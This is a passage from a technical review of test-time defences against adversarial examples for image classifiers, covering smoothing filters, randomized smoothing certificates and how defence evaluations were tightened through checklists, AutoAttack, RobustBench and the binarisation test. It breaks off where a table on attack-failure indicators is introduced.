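Tang and colleagues also reported that edge-preserving filters did not reliably beat simpler ones. They suggest that a filter designed to protect structure in a picture may also protect structure in strong adversarial noise. This is consistent with how a bilateral filter treats a single bright pixel as an edge and leaves it unchanged.

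Smoothing the three colour channels together was no better than smoothing them one at a time. This is disappointing because the main attraction of modified curvature motion for colour images was that it handled all the channels as one surface.

The study's software could smooth the network's internal values at any layer as well as the image. Other researchers had reported success with this kind of denoising when they built it into the network and trained the two together. Without retraining, smoothing the internal values became less useful once the image itself had been smoothed enough.

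All of these methods assume that attacked images are noisier than clean ones. Tang and colleagues call this a strong assumption and warn that it might not hold for more advanced attacks in the future.

Fan's dissertation describes the observation that led to the study. Fan trained a detector to tell clean images from attacked ones, then attacked the adversarial examples a second time to push them back to their correct labels. On ImageNet, the network classified 99.32% of the twice-attacked images correctly, but the detector classified none of them as clean. It had apparently learned to recognise traces of the attack, whether or not the final label was right. When Fan smoothed attacked images, the detector classified more of them as clean. This is good evidence that ordinary gradient attacks leave a noisy trace that a trained detector can find.

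Attacks can be designed to survive smoothing. Competitors in the 2017 NIPS contest fooled filtered networks with smoothed perturbations, so the more advanced attacks that Tang and colleagues expected already existed before their study. By 2020 Fan was more cautious, writing that smoothing is not generally considered widely effective because in theory it works only against high-frequency noise.

### Proposed changes to testing

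Tang and colleagues declined to name a best filter, since anyone could pick images to support a different choice. They recommended that tests vary the strength of a defence and show the whole curve, rather than compare methods at a few fixed settings. They also recommended that researchers look beyond average accuracy and compare the individual images that a defence can repair with those that it cannot. Fan later called for stricter measures "at finer levels and larger scales".

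To let others check their work, they published their code and the attacked images, and promised to release the subsets on which each filter scored 100%. This is probably the most practical of their proposals, because other groups can compare filters on the same attacked images and check whether a result depends on which images were selected. However, stored attacks are computed in advance and cannot take account of a defence invented later, so sharing them does not make defence-unaware tests any harder.

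They also asked for a more comprehensive metric but did not define one. Their experiments suggest it would need to include, among other things, the lowest accuracy over different attack lengths and the spread across classes. They did not propose testing with attacks computed through the filter, although Carlini and colleagues had argued earlier in 2019 that a test without such attacks was only a bare minimum. A graph of accuracy against smoothing strength would be far more informative with two more curves, one for clean images and one for PGD computed through the filter at each strength.

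## Averaging over noisy copies, and what it can prove

A smoothing filter averages neighbouring pixels, and the network then classifies a single smoothed image. Another kind of smoothing averages the network's answers instead. The system classifies many randomly altered copies of the image and returns the most common answer. The copies need not be smooth, and adding Gaussian noise makes each one much grainier than the original.

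With Gaussian noise, the votes also give a proof that no change to the input below a certain size can alter the answer. Better attacks could defeat the filters and denoisers of 2017 and 2018, but they cannot overturn a valid proof. However, the proof often covers only very small changes.

### From random transformations to random noise

The first random defences were meant to make attacks harder, and came with no proof. One was Xie and colleagues' random resizing, which EOT defeated in 2018. Some researchers responded by adding more randomness, including Raff and colleagues, who in 2019 proposed BaRT, a "barrage" of 25 kinds of image transformation, each with random settings. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues report in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (2022) that breaking BaRT took three years and a complicated purpose-built attack.

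Lecuyer and colleagues developed PixelDP, which adds noise from a known distribution. They used inequalities from differential privacy, a theory that limits how much one person's data can affect a published result, to prove a limit on how far a small change to an image could shift the network's answers. They also trained the first ImageNet classifier with such a guarantee. Li and colleagues proved a stronger guarantee. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, then proved the strongest one possible for Gaussian noise and gave the method its present name, randomized smoothing.

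### The theorem

Let $f$ be any classifier, and let $\eta$ be noise that shifts every colour value independently by a normally distributed amount with standard deviation $\sigma$. The smoothed classifier $g$ returns the class that $f$ is most likely to give to a noisy copy:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; P\big(f(x+\eta) = c\big), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

Suppose $f$ gives class A to noisy copies of $x$ with probability at least $p_A$, and gives every other class with probability at most $p_B$, which is no larger than $p_A$. Then $g(x+\delta)$ is also A for every perturbation $\delta$ whose $L_2$ size is below the certified radius

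$$R = \sigma \cdot \frac{\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)}{2}.$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. A normally distributed value has a 90% chance of lying less than 1.28 standard deviations above its average, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.9) = 1.28$. The function is zero at 0.5 and 2.33 at 0.99. In practice, Cohen and colleagues assume the worst case, in which all the remaining votes go to one rival class. Then $p_B = 1 - p_A$ and the formula becomes $R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p_A = 0.9$, the radius is $0.5 \times 1.28 = 0.64$.

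To see why this holds, picture the noisy copies of $x$ as a round cloud of points, with $f$ answering A on 90% of the cloud. A perturbation $\delta$ moves the whole cloud. Nobody knows where the other 10% lies, so the proof assumes it lies where it can do the most harm. Moving the cloud adds most weight, relative to what was there before, to the points furthest in the direction of $\delta$. The worst arrangement therefore puts all the wrong answers on that side, beyond a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$. For 10% of the cloud to lie beyond it, the boundary must be 0.64 from the centre. After the move, A's share of the cloud is at least

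$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right).$$

A perturbation of size 0.4 can lower the share of noisy copies classified as A from 90% to 69% at worst, so A is still the majority prediction. At size 0.64, the share can fall to 50%, so a majority for A is no longer guaranteed.

The argument uses only the vote shares, not information about how $f$ works. It also shows why the radius cannot be improved without such information. For any larger perturbation, the classifier with the flat boundary has the same vote shares but gives a different answer.

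Noise does not make every classifier more robust. Cohen and colleagues show that if $f$ is linear and has two classes, $g$ gives the same answers as $f$, and the certified radius equals the true distance to the decision boundary. The six-pixel classifier described earlier has a clean score of 0.6 and weights of length 5.48, so its radius is 0.11 whatever the value of $\sigma$. Neural networks can gain from the vote because their decision boundaries are irregular. A small region of wrong answers near an image may contain an adversarial example, but very few of the noisy copies fall inside it.

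### Counting the votes

Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling. Their procedure for certifying one image has four steps:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and pick the most common class, A.
2. Classify 100,000 new noisy copies and count the votes for A.
3. Compute a lower limit for $p_A$ that has at most a 0.1% chance of being too high.
4. If the limit is above 0.5, return A and the radius. Otherwise abstain.

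The second step needs new noisy copies because a class may win the first count partly by luck, in which case its share of that count would be too high.

If the classifier labels 90,000 of the 100,000 copies A, the lower limit is about 0.897, and with $\sigma = 0.5$ the radius is 0.63. If it labels all 100,000 A, the limit is $0.001^{1/100000}$, or 0.99993, and the radius is about 1.9. Even a classifier that labelled every possible image A would get no larger radius from 100,000 copies. Using a million copies, all labelled A, would raise the radius only to about 2.2.

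With a ResNet-50 as the base classifier, certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds. Classifying an image without certifying a radius is much faster, and took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies. In this mode, the system abstains if the two leading classes are too close, which happened on 12% of ImageNet images with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000.

Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of images that the system classifies correctly and certifies to at least that radius. Cohen and colleagues measured it on 500 ImageNet images and chose the best of several noise levels for each radius.

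| $L_2$ radius | Certified accuracy | Clean accuracy | Best $\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% | 1.00 |

Noise level has the same kind of trade-off as filter strength. More noise makes larger radii possible but leaves less of the picture for the network to recognise. These results also required training the network on noisy images, so they are not results for a defence applied only at test time.

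### What a certificate covers

A certificate holds against every attack within the radius, even if the attacker knows the network and the noise level and has unlimited computing time. Apart from the small sampling error, no attack can reduce accuracy at radius 0.5 below 49%. Certified accuracy is therefore a lower bound on robust accuracy, whereas testing with a particular attack gives an upper bound.

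The certificate guarantees that changes smaller than the radius won't alter the answer, but the answer may still be wrong. If an image was attacked before it arrived, the system may attach a large radius to a wrong label. Even then, if the radius is 0.8 and the attacker's change was smaller, the original image would have got the same label.

The guarantee also describes an ideal vote over infinitely many copies. A system that samples 100 copies can still abstain, and Cohen and colleagues note that an attacker can cause this within the certified radius by making the top two classes almost equally likely. The permitted error applies to each image separately, so on average up to about ten in 10,000 certificates may be wrong.

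The most serious limit is the choice of norm. An attacker with an $L_\infty$ budget of $\varepsilon$ can move all 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour image, for an $L_2$ size of

$$\varepsilon\sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 388\,\varepsilon.$$

An $L_2$ radius of 0.5 therefore covers an $L_\infty$ budget of only $0.5/388 = 0.0013$, or 0.33/255, which is a third of one brightness step. Covering the common test budget of 4/255 would require a radius of 6.1. With 100,000 votes the largest possible radius is about $3.8\sigma$, so $\sigma$ would have to be at least 1.6, while the whole range from black to white is only 1.

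Larger pictures do not solve this. Cohen and colleagues point out that a network can tolerate more noise at higher resolution, which allows larger $L_2$ radii. But if the tolerable noise grows in proportion to the picture's width, so does the factor of 388, and the guarantee for each pixel does not change. *Smoothed Inference for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (Nemcovsky, Zheltonozhskii and colleagues, 2019) observed that no one had achieved practical $L_\infty$ certificates and that it was unclear whether anyone could.

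### Certifying a network without retraining it

Ordinary networks cope badly with this much noise. At $\sigma = 0.25$, the noise on a 224 by 224 image has an $L_2$ size of about 97, nearly 200 times a certified radius of 0.5. Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Denoised Smoothing*, kept the existing network and put a denoiser $D$ in front of it, so that the vote becomes

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; P\big(f(D(x+\eta)) = c\big).$$

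The denoiser in denoised smoothing only has to remove Gaussian noise that the defender added at a known strength, whereas Liao and colleagues' earlier denoiser, which Athalye and Carlini broke, had to remove whatever perturbation an attacker chose. The theorem applies to any base classifier, including a denoiser followed by a network, so an attacker who knows the denoiser still cannot change the answer with a perturbation inside the certified radius.

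Salman and colleagues trained a separate denoiser for each noise level. Training the denoiser to restore the original pixels worked less well than training it so that the network gave the same answer on the denoised image as on the clean one. The second method needs gradients through the network, so they used other classifiers as substitutes for networks whose internals they could not access. The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet, with clean accuracy in brackets.

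| Base classifier | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | 4% (12%) | 0% (0%) |
| With denoiser, no access to the network's internals | 31% (56%) | 12% (34%) |
| With denoiser, full access | 33% (60%) | 14% (38%) |
| ResNet-50 trained on noisy images | 52% (70%) | 39% (62%) |

The denoiser recovered more than half of the certified accuracy that noise training gives at radius 0.5, but much less at radius 1.0. Lack of access to the classifier's network lowered certified accuracy by only two percentage points. Salman and colleagues also used the method with commercial image-recognition services from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Clarifai, whose networks they could not inspect.

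In 2023, Carlini and another group of co-authors replaced the specially trained denoiser with a diffusion model, a network that learns to generate pictures by removing noise. This is close to what denoised smoothing requires, so an existing diffusion model works without further training. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) follows their ImageNet setup, which pairs a publicly available diffusion model with BEiT-large, a classifier that labels 88.6% of clean images correctly. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025), which drops the single fixed noise level, also uses diffusion models as denoisers.

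*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reported the highest certified $L_2$ accuracy on ImageNet up to September 2025. Diffusion models estimate the added noise with small errors, so the cleaned pictures differ from the photographs the classifier was trained on. The new method improves on Carlini's version by training the classifier to withstand these errors. However, it loses that version's main attraction for operators, which was that they didn't have to retrain the classifier.

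### Averaging without a proof

Several groups have averaged over altered copies of the input simply to raise accuracy under attack. Nemcovsky and colleagues used networks adversarially trained with random noise in their weights, and took a vote over up to 512 noisy copies. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, the best earlier defence in their comparison kept 48.8% accuracy under seven-step PGD. Voting raised this to 55.9%, and a version trained against 56-step attacks reached 60.1%, with clean accuracy of 78.1%.

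Seven steps of PGD were probably too few. Nemcovsky and colleagues also ran NAttack, a black-box attack, which reduced an ordinary adversarially trained network to 33.1% accuracy, compared with 39.1% under PGD. Such a network has usable gradients and no random parts, so a black-box attack should not beat a white-box one at the same budget. Against the voting defence, NAttack left 51.6% accuracy, compared with 55.9% under PGD, but the vote used only eight copies, which may explain part of the gap.

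In *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness via Test-time Transformation Ensembling*, Pérez, Alfarra and colleagues (2021) averaged a network's scores over the original image, its mirror image and a fixed set of slightly shifted crops. This method uses no randomness, so it avoids the difficulty of attacking a random system. Gradients pass through all of these operations, so the researchers could run AutoAttack on the complete system. Across seven adversarially trained or similarly hardened CIFAR-10 networks, robust accuracy at 8/255 rose by an average of 2.0 points, with almost no change in accuracy on clean images. On ImageNet at 16/255, robust accuracy rose from 4.2% to 6.4% for one such network.

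These gains are small but more believable than most, because the attacks took the defence into account. Pérez and colleagues also checked for gradient masking, and found that accuracy fell as they gave the attack more steps and dropped almost to zero when they raised the perturbation budget to 64/255.

Pérez and colleagues ran the same test with a Gaussian filter in place of the flips and crops. The mildest filter lowered robust accuracy from 53.1% to 50.2% and clean accuracy from 84.9% to 81.6%, while the strongest lowered robust accuracy to 45.7%. They attribute the drop to a mismatch with training, since the network had been trained on flipped and cropped images but not blurred ones. They found that crops also lowered robust accuracy for a network trained without them.

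Stochastic resonance is a technique from signal processing that recovers detail from a coarse measurement by disturbing the signal several times and averaging. Lao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles*, adapted it to adversarial examples. Their defence shifts the image by up to $d$ pixels in each direction, which gives $N = (2d+1)^2$ copies, or 49 for $d = 3$. It then averages the network's internal features instead of its final answers:

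$$\hat\phi(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} A_i\big(\phi(g_i(x))\big).$$

Here $g_i$ shifts the image, $\phi$ computes the features, and $A_i$ shifts the features back into alignment. The later layers of the network run once, on the averaged features. Because the features stay aligned with the image, the method also works for tasks such as depth estimation, which needs a prediction for every pixel.

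Lao and colleagues argue that the attack disturbs the features of each copy differently, so the disturbances should partly cancel. If they were unrelated, averaging 49 copies would shrink them by a factor of seven. But the measured correlation between copies was between 0.3 and 0.4 in most layers of an ImageNet network under a defence-aware attack. If the disturbances are of similar size and have a correlation of $\rho$, their average is

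$$\sqrt{\frac{1+(N-1)\rho}{N}}$$

times as large as one of them. For $N = 49$ and $\rho = 0.37$ this is 0.62, so averaging removes a little over a third of the disturbance, when unrelated disturbances would shrink by 86%.

The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for an adversarially trained ResNet-18 at 8/255. In the third row, an image counts as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under each of FGSM, both versions of PGD and a Carlini-Wagner attack.

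| Attack | No averaging | Averaging, defence-unaware attack | Averaging, defence-aware attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 56.2% | 61.0% | 58.8% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 46.4% | 55.2% | 52.4% |
| All of these attacks | 45.9% | 53.7% | 51.0% |
| AutoAttack | 44.1% | 49.8% | – |

About a third of the gain disappeared when the attacks included the averaging. Even without taking the defence into account, AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 49.8%, lower than any of the defence-aware attacks did. A defence-aware AutoAttack might well leave a gain closer to the two points that Pérez and colleagues found.

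The largest improvements have weaker support, because Lao and colleagues give no accuracy for them under defence-aware attacks. With $d = 3$, accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 rose from 0.03% to 65.4% for MLP-Mixer, a different network design that had no adversarial training. That is higher than any score for the adversarially trained ResNet-18 in the table. On ImageNet, the method raised a vision transformer's accuracy to 42.5% at 4/255, recovering 55.8% of the accuracy lost to PGD.

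Lao and colleagues count the memory needed for a defence-aware attack as an advantage of the defence, because it rises from 346 megabytes to 10.6 gigabytes for a single image. An attacker can avoid most of this increase by computing the averaged features once and then backpropagating through the 49 copies one at a time. The attack then takes longer but needs little extra memory.

### Why random preprocessing rarely stops an attacker

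Gao and colleagues repeated earlier EOT attacks on random defences with a single random draw per step, which reduces EOT to ordinary PGD run through the defence. Against Xie and colleagues' random resizing, ordinary PGD succeeded on every image with 200 gradient computations per image, compared with 30,000 for the EOT attack. Against Guo and colleagues' transformations, it succeeded on 99% of images with 1,000 computations instead of 30,000. It also succeeded in 96% to 100% of cases against three other random defences.

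PGD takes many small steps, each against a new random version of the defence, so errors from individual draws tend to cancel over the course of the attack, much as they do within a single EOT step. Most of these defences were not random enough to prevent this cancellation.

Adding more randomness creates a different problem, because it also confuses the network. The usual remedy is to train the network on transformed images until it gives the same answer whatever the transformation. But a network that ignores the transformation completely behaves as if the defence were not there. Gao and colleagues prove this trade-off for a simple case with two classes. Each input is a single number, drawn from a normal distribution centred at $-1$ for one class and $+1$ for the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The classifier goes by the sign. The defence adds random noise with an average of 1 and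 a standard deviation of $\sigma$. With $\sigma = 1$ and an attack budget of 0.5, their formulas give these figures:

| Classifier | Correct without attack | Correct under attack | Right answers that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |
| Noise added | 71.1% | 60.9% | 85.7% |
| Noise added, classifier refitted | 76.0% | 63.8% | 83.9% |
| Refitted, with majority vote | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |

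Gao and colleagues measure robustness by the last column, where noise appears to help until refitting and voting remove the benefit. The middle column shows that noise lowered the share of inputs classified correctly under attack from 69.1% to 60.9%. The last column rose only because the classifier got fewer inputs right before the attack.

They found a similar pattern in experiments on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with attacks at 8/255 computed through the defence. Using up to six of BaRT's transformations, they fine-tuned the network until it classified more than 90% of clean images correctly. The attacks then succeeded almost every time. With Gaussian noise at $\sigma$ of 0.3 or more, targeted attacks were nearly impossible on networks not trained on noise, but they became much more effective after fine-tuning.

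These results do not contradict Cohen and colleagues' theorem. On a 224 by 224 image, a budget of 8/255 allows perturbations with an $L_2$ norm of up to 12.2, several times the largest radius in their ImageNet results. Voting also cannot help in the one-dimensional example, because its classifier is linear.

EOT helps when the noise is strong. Gao and colleagues ran targeted attacks on ImageNet networks that were trained with noise and classified each image by majority vote over 500 noisy copies. At $\sigma = 0.25$, ordinary PGD did well if it ran for enough steps. At $\sigma = 0.5$, 100 steps with ten noise draws per step succeeded on 40.3% of images, while 1,000 steps with one draw per step succeeded on 34.8%, using the same total of 1,000 gradients. With this much noise, the sign of a gradient value is often wrong when computed from a single draw, and averaging several draws before taking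 the sign makes it more reliable.

When the noise is weak, EOT can do worse than an attack that leaves the noise out. In *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026) built ROSS, a detector for images unlike those a network was trained on. ROSS scores 25 noisy copies of an image with $\sigma = 0.1$ and combines the median score with a measure of how much the scores vary. They measured AUROC, the chance that the detector ranks a random familiar image above a random unfamiliar one, where 50% is guessing. At a perturbation budget of 4/255, an EOT attack on a five-copy version left AUROC about three points higher than PGD on the underlying score without noise. They explain that EOT has to estimate its gradient from noisy samples, while the noiseless gradient is precise.

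They also cite Gao and colleagues for the rule that EOT offers no advantage below $\sigma = 0.5$, but the ImageNet comparison used only 0.25 and 0.5, which is too few values to support so exact a threshold. A defence-aware attack that does worse than a defence-unaware one has not found the best perturbation, so a tester should run both and report the defence's lower score.

ROSS also shows how noise can make a score look stable by making the detector less useful. With $\sigma = 0.025$, a PGD attack at 8/255 that raised the scores of unfamiliar images cut AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 91.2% to 18.9%. With $\sigma = 0.25$, the attack cut it only from 58.8% to 50.5%, but the detector was little better than guessing even without an attack.

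## New rules for testing a defence, 2019 to 2026

A defence can keep high accuracy because it works or because the attack was too weak. From 2019 onwards, researchers tried to make the two cases easier to tell apart by drawing up a checklist, a standard set of attacks and a public ranking with entry rules. Later, they devised ways to test the attacks themselves.

### The 2019 checklist

Carlini and colleagues based their February 2019 checklist on errors that had already spoiled published tests. It starts with the threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Without one, nobody can prove a claim of robustness wrong. The threat model also limits which attacks count as breaking the defence. If a defence's inventors claim that it withstands $L_2$ changes of up to 1.5, an attack that makes a larger change does not count.

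Most of the other items catch a particular mistake:

- Attack the whole defence, from the incoming image to the final label.
- Double the number of attack steps. If more images are then misclassified, the first run was too short.
- If the defence is random, fix its random choices and attack that version. An attack that fails even then is probably faulty.
- Try an attack that needs no gradients, and check that it rarely succeeds on images where the gradient-based attack failed.
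- Turn the defence's strength down and confirm that the network becomes vulnerable.
- Report accuracy on clean images, and publish the code and the trained network.

These checks are easy to run on a smoothing filter. A mean filter with a 1×1 window leaves the image unchanged, so PGD should reduce accuracy to almost zero. The tester can then widen the window and run PGD through the filter at each width. If accuracy jumps to 60% with a 3×3 window, the most likely cause is a mistake in the attack, since Carlini and Wagner had found that this filter gave no protection.

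The request for code came from the experience of Athalye and colleagues, who spent five times as long rebuilding the ICLR 2018 defences as attacking them.

Carlini and colleagues call the items on the list "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete test. A useless defence could pass them all, and adversarial training, one of the strongest defences known, does not meet every one. The list is a good way to find errors in a test, but they warn that following it without thinking would probably do harm.

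### Thirteen defences with defence-aware tests

Researchers quickly adopted the main demand, which was to test defences with attacks that take the defence into account. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues reported that the share of defences tested this way rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They selected thirteen defences from three leading conferences and got past every one, although nearly all of these defences had already been through some test of this kind. The researchers behind twelve of the defences confirmed the results.

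None of this required new techniques. The inventors had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without considering how to adapt it to their own. Three of the thirteen defences resemble the smoothing methods of 2017 and 2018, and each failed for a different reason.

Mixup inference blends the incoming image with several other images and averages the network's predictions on the blends. Its inventors tested it with an attack they considered adaptive, which ran several ordinary attacks that ignored the blending and averaged the resulting images. This worked no better than the ordinary attacks alone. Tramèr and colleagues instead used EOT to average the gradients through the blending, which reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 57% to 43.9%. The same adversarially trained network scored 42.5% without the blending, so the defence added only 1.4 percentage points.

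ME-Net discards random pixels and rebuilds the picture from the rest, much like Guo and colleagues' total variation minimisation, and trains the network on the rebuilt pictures. Its inventors used BPDA for the rebuilding step but did not average over the random choice of pixels. With both BPDA and EOT, accuracy fell to 15% at a budget of 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues could not reduce accuracy further by removing the rebuilding step, which suggests that the remaining robustness came from the training.

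The third defence splits an image into wave patterns and keeps only the strongest, to remove $L_0$ changes. Its inventors had not tested it against a defence-aware attack. An attack computed through the defence had to change a median of 14.8 pixels, compared with 15 for an undefended network.

Sometimes the attack only needed better settings. The inventors of one defence, a group of networks trained to disagree with one another, had run PGD for ten small steps. Tramèr and colleagues improved the attack in stages, on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.01:

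| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original PGD, 10 steps | 48% |
| Step size three times as large | 26% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts per image | 7% |
| A different attack on the images that remained | 0% |

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that, for any given attack, someone can build a weak defence that stops it, which they called an informal "no-free-lunch" theorem. A tester therefore has to design the attack around the defence, a job that Tramèr and colleagues did not expect any automated tool to do fully. They also wrote that some of the ideas behind the defences might improve robustness in another form, but that a convincing claim would need a strong defence-aware test.

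### AutoAttack and its fixed settings

Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein took almost the opposite approach in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*. Their ensemble, AutoAttack, runs the same four attacks with the same settings on every network. They had noticed that even researchers who tried to follow the 2019 guidelines often tested their defences badly, and they blamed the need to retune attacks each time.

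Two of the four attacks are versions of Auto-PGD, which adjusts its step size automatically. It starts with a step size of twice the perturbation budget to search widely. At set points, such as steps 22 and 41 of 100, it checks its progress. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or the best result has stopped improving, it halves the step size and returns to the best image found so far.

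The first version uses the cross-entropy loss, which fails if the network is extremely confident. Suppose the three largest logits are 10, 6 and 2, and the correct class has the 10. The network gives that class a probability of about 98%, and the gradient is small but usable. If every logit is multiplied by 100, the labels stay the same, but the probability rounds to exactly 1 in the computer's arithmetic. The gradient is then zero, so PGD has no direction to step in.

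The second version therefore uses a loss that does not depend on the scale of the logits:

$$\text{loss} = \frac{b - a}{s_1 - s_3}.$$

Here $a$ is the logit of the correct class, $b$ is the largest logit among the other classes, and $s_1$ and $s_3$ are the largest and third-largest logits overall. In the example, the loss is $(6-10)/(10-2) = -0.5$ both before and after the multiplication. AutoAttack uses a targeted form of this loss, aiming at each of the nine most likely wrong classes in turn.

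The third attack, FAB, takes nine wrong labels and searches for the smallest change that produces each one. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It tries random changes and keeps those that move the network's scores towards a wrong label, using up to 5,000 queries. An image counts as robust only if none of the four attacks makes the network misclassify it.

Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to test 49 networks from recent papers, none of which had random parts. Accuracy was lower than the papers had reported for all but one network. The gap was more than 10 points for 13 networks and more than 30 for eight. For the remaining network, the result was within 0.03 points of the published figure, which the network's inventors had obtained with 180 restarts of a 200-step attack.

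Using several attacks mattered because any one of them could fail badly. One network kept 89.5% accuracy under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy loss but 0% with the other loss. A researcher who has spent a year on a defence has little incentive to keep tuning an attack that has failed to break it. AutoAttack's fixed settings remove the need for tuning and make scores from different papers easier to compare.

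Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test. They ran it on four defences that Tramèr and colleagues also studied, and it only partly broke two that Tramèr and colleagues broke completely. One of these was k-winners-take-all, which keeps only the largest values in each layer of a network, so that the loss changes abruptly as the image changes. Its inventors reported 52.4% accuracy, but AutoAttack reduced this to 18.5%. In their own test, Tramèr and colleagues reduced it to 0.16% by averaging over 20,000 slightly altered copies of the image to estimate a smoother gradient.

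### What RobustBench leaves out

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) is a public ranking of defended networks based on AutoAttack. The organisers run the test, with fixed $L_\infty$ budgets of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. If anyone finds a stronger attack on an entry, the ranking also shows the lower accuracy.

RobustBench excludes defences whose gradients are generally zero, defences that make random choices, and defences that run an optimisation for each image. Croce and colleagues argue that no standard attack is reliable against these, and that such defences often hinder attacks without making the network much more robust. Applied to the smoothing methods of 2017 and 2018, the rules work out like this:

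| Image processing | Allowed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, Gaussian, median or bilateral filter | Yes | Usable gradient, no randomness |
| Colour rounding, JPEG compression | No | Rounding makes the gradient zero |
| Random crops, pixel deflection | No | Random choices |
| Total variation minimisation | No | Optimisation for each image |

Without such rules, a filter with no useful gradient could score well against AutoAttack without being robust. If the filter rounds colours to 16 levels, for example, three of AutoAttack's four attacks have no gradient to follow. The fourth, Square Attack, doesn't need one, but its 5,000 random tries may miss an adversarial image that BPDA would find quickly.

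Randomness weakens the attacks too. It makes single gradients unreliable, and it can also undo FAB's result, because FAB stops as soon as it crosses the decision boundary and a slightly different random draw can put the image back on the correct side. Square Attack may keep a change that seemed to help only because of a lucky draw.

Croce and Hein wrote a separate version of AutoAttack for random defences, which averages 20 gradients or scores at each step and leaves out FAB. It reduced ME-Net's accuracy from the reported 40.8% to 18.2%, close to the 15% that Tramèr and colleagues reached. The standard version does not do this averaging, even when a tester runs it on a random filter. AutoAttack now warns users when a network appears to break one of the rules. It also prints a warning if Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks have finished, because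 that suggests gradient masking.

*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) recommends avoiding randomness where possible. Randomness makes a defence harder to test, often isn't needed for robustness, and can help an attacker who keeps trying. If an adversarial image has a 10% chance of fooling a random filter, an attacker who can submit it 22 times has about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. A filter without randomness would give the same answer every time. A majority vote over many noisy copies reduces this problem because the vote varies much less than a single prediction.

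Croce and colleagues acknowledge that the exclusions may bias the ranking. The best entries were all forms of adversarial training, but many test-time defences were ineligible, so the ranking is not evidence that these defences do worse. The organisers planned to relax the rules if reliable standard tests appeared. Croce and another group published separate advice in 2022 on testing defences that optimise for each image.

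### Planting adversarial examples for the attack to find

When an attack fails, a tester usually cannot tell whether there was anything to find. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, got around this by changing the network so that an adversarial example certainly exists. They call it the binarisation test, because the changed network has only two classes. For each test image it works as follows:

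1. Make some copies of the image with small random changes, well inside the perturbation budget, and some with changes that use the whole budget.
2. Run all the copies through the defended network and record the values that enter its last layer.
3. Replace the last layer with a new one, trained to label the first group 0 and the second group 1 without a single error.
4. Run the original attack from the unaltered image and see whether it finds anything within the budget that the network labels 1.

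The copies from the second group are all valid answers, so a sound attack should succeed on nearly every image. Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at 95%. They also ran a random search with about as many tries as the attack had steps. If the random search does as well as the attack, the test was too easy to show whether the attack is sound.

They applied this to the original tests of thirteen published defences, and eleven of the tests failed. In one case the attack found the planted example for only 4% of images. A setting in the code had let part of the network change during the attack. Once they fixed it and raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75, the attack found every planted example, and the defence's accuracy fell from 60.15% to 1% or less.

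Two attacks wrongly passed the binarisation test. One worked properly, but its users had given it the network's predicted labels instead of the true ones, so when the network had already misclassified an image, the attack sometimes corrected the mistake. The test cannot detect this error, because the new last layer makes no mistakes on clean images. The other attack passed because the planted examples were so easy to find that random search succeeded more than 75% of the time.

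The tester would treat a smoothing filter as the first part of the network, so the planted examples are changes that still have an effect after smoothing. An attack that ignores the filter should miss many of these examples, because it would use much of its budget on changes that the filter removes. Mixup inference, the blending defence, was among the thirteen, and its original test failed. Tramèr and colleagues' attack on it did better but still fell short of the pass mark, so a stronger attack may exist.

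Some filters would need a modified test. If colour rounding turns a copy from each group into the same picture, no last layer can separate the two copies, and the tester has to skip the image. With a random filter, a planted example may stop working when the filter makes new random choices, so the tester would need to fix those choices or average over them.

How hard to make the test is partly a matter of judgement. The new last layer's decision boundary can be close to the planted examples, which makes them hard to find, or further away. Zimmermann and colleagues advise starting with the hardest version and easing it until the attack succeeds almost every time. If the attack can't do that on any version, or if random search does nearly as well, it fails the test. Passing shows only that the attack can find examples of this kind.

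### Warning lights for attacks

In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) monitored the attack while it ran. They defined six indicators of failure and suggested a repair for each. The last column of the table shows how they apply to smoothing.

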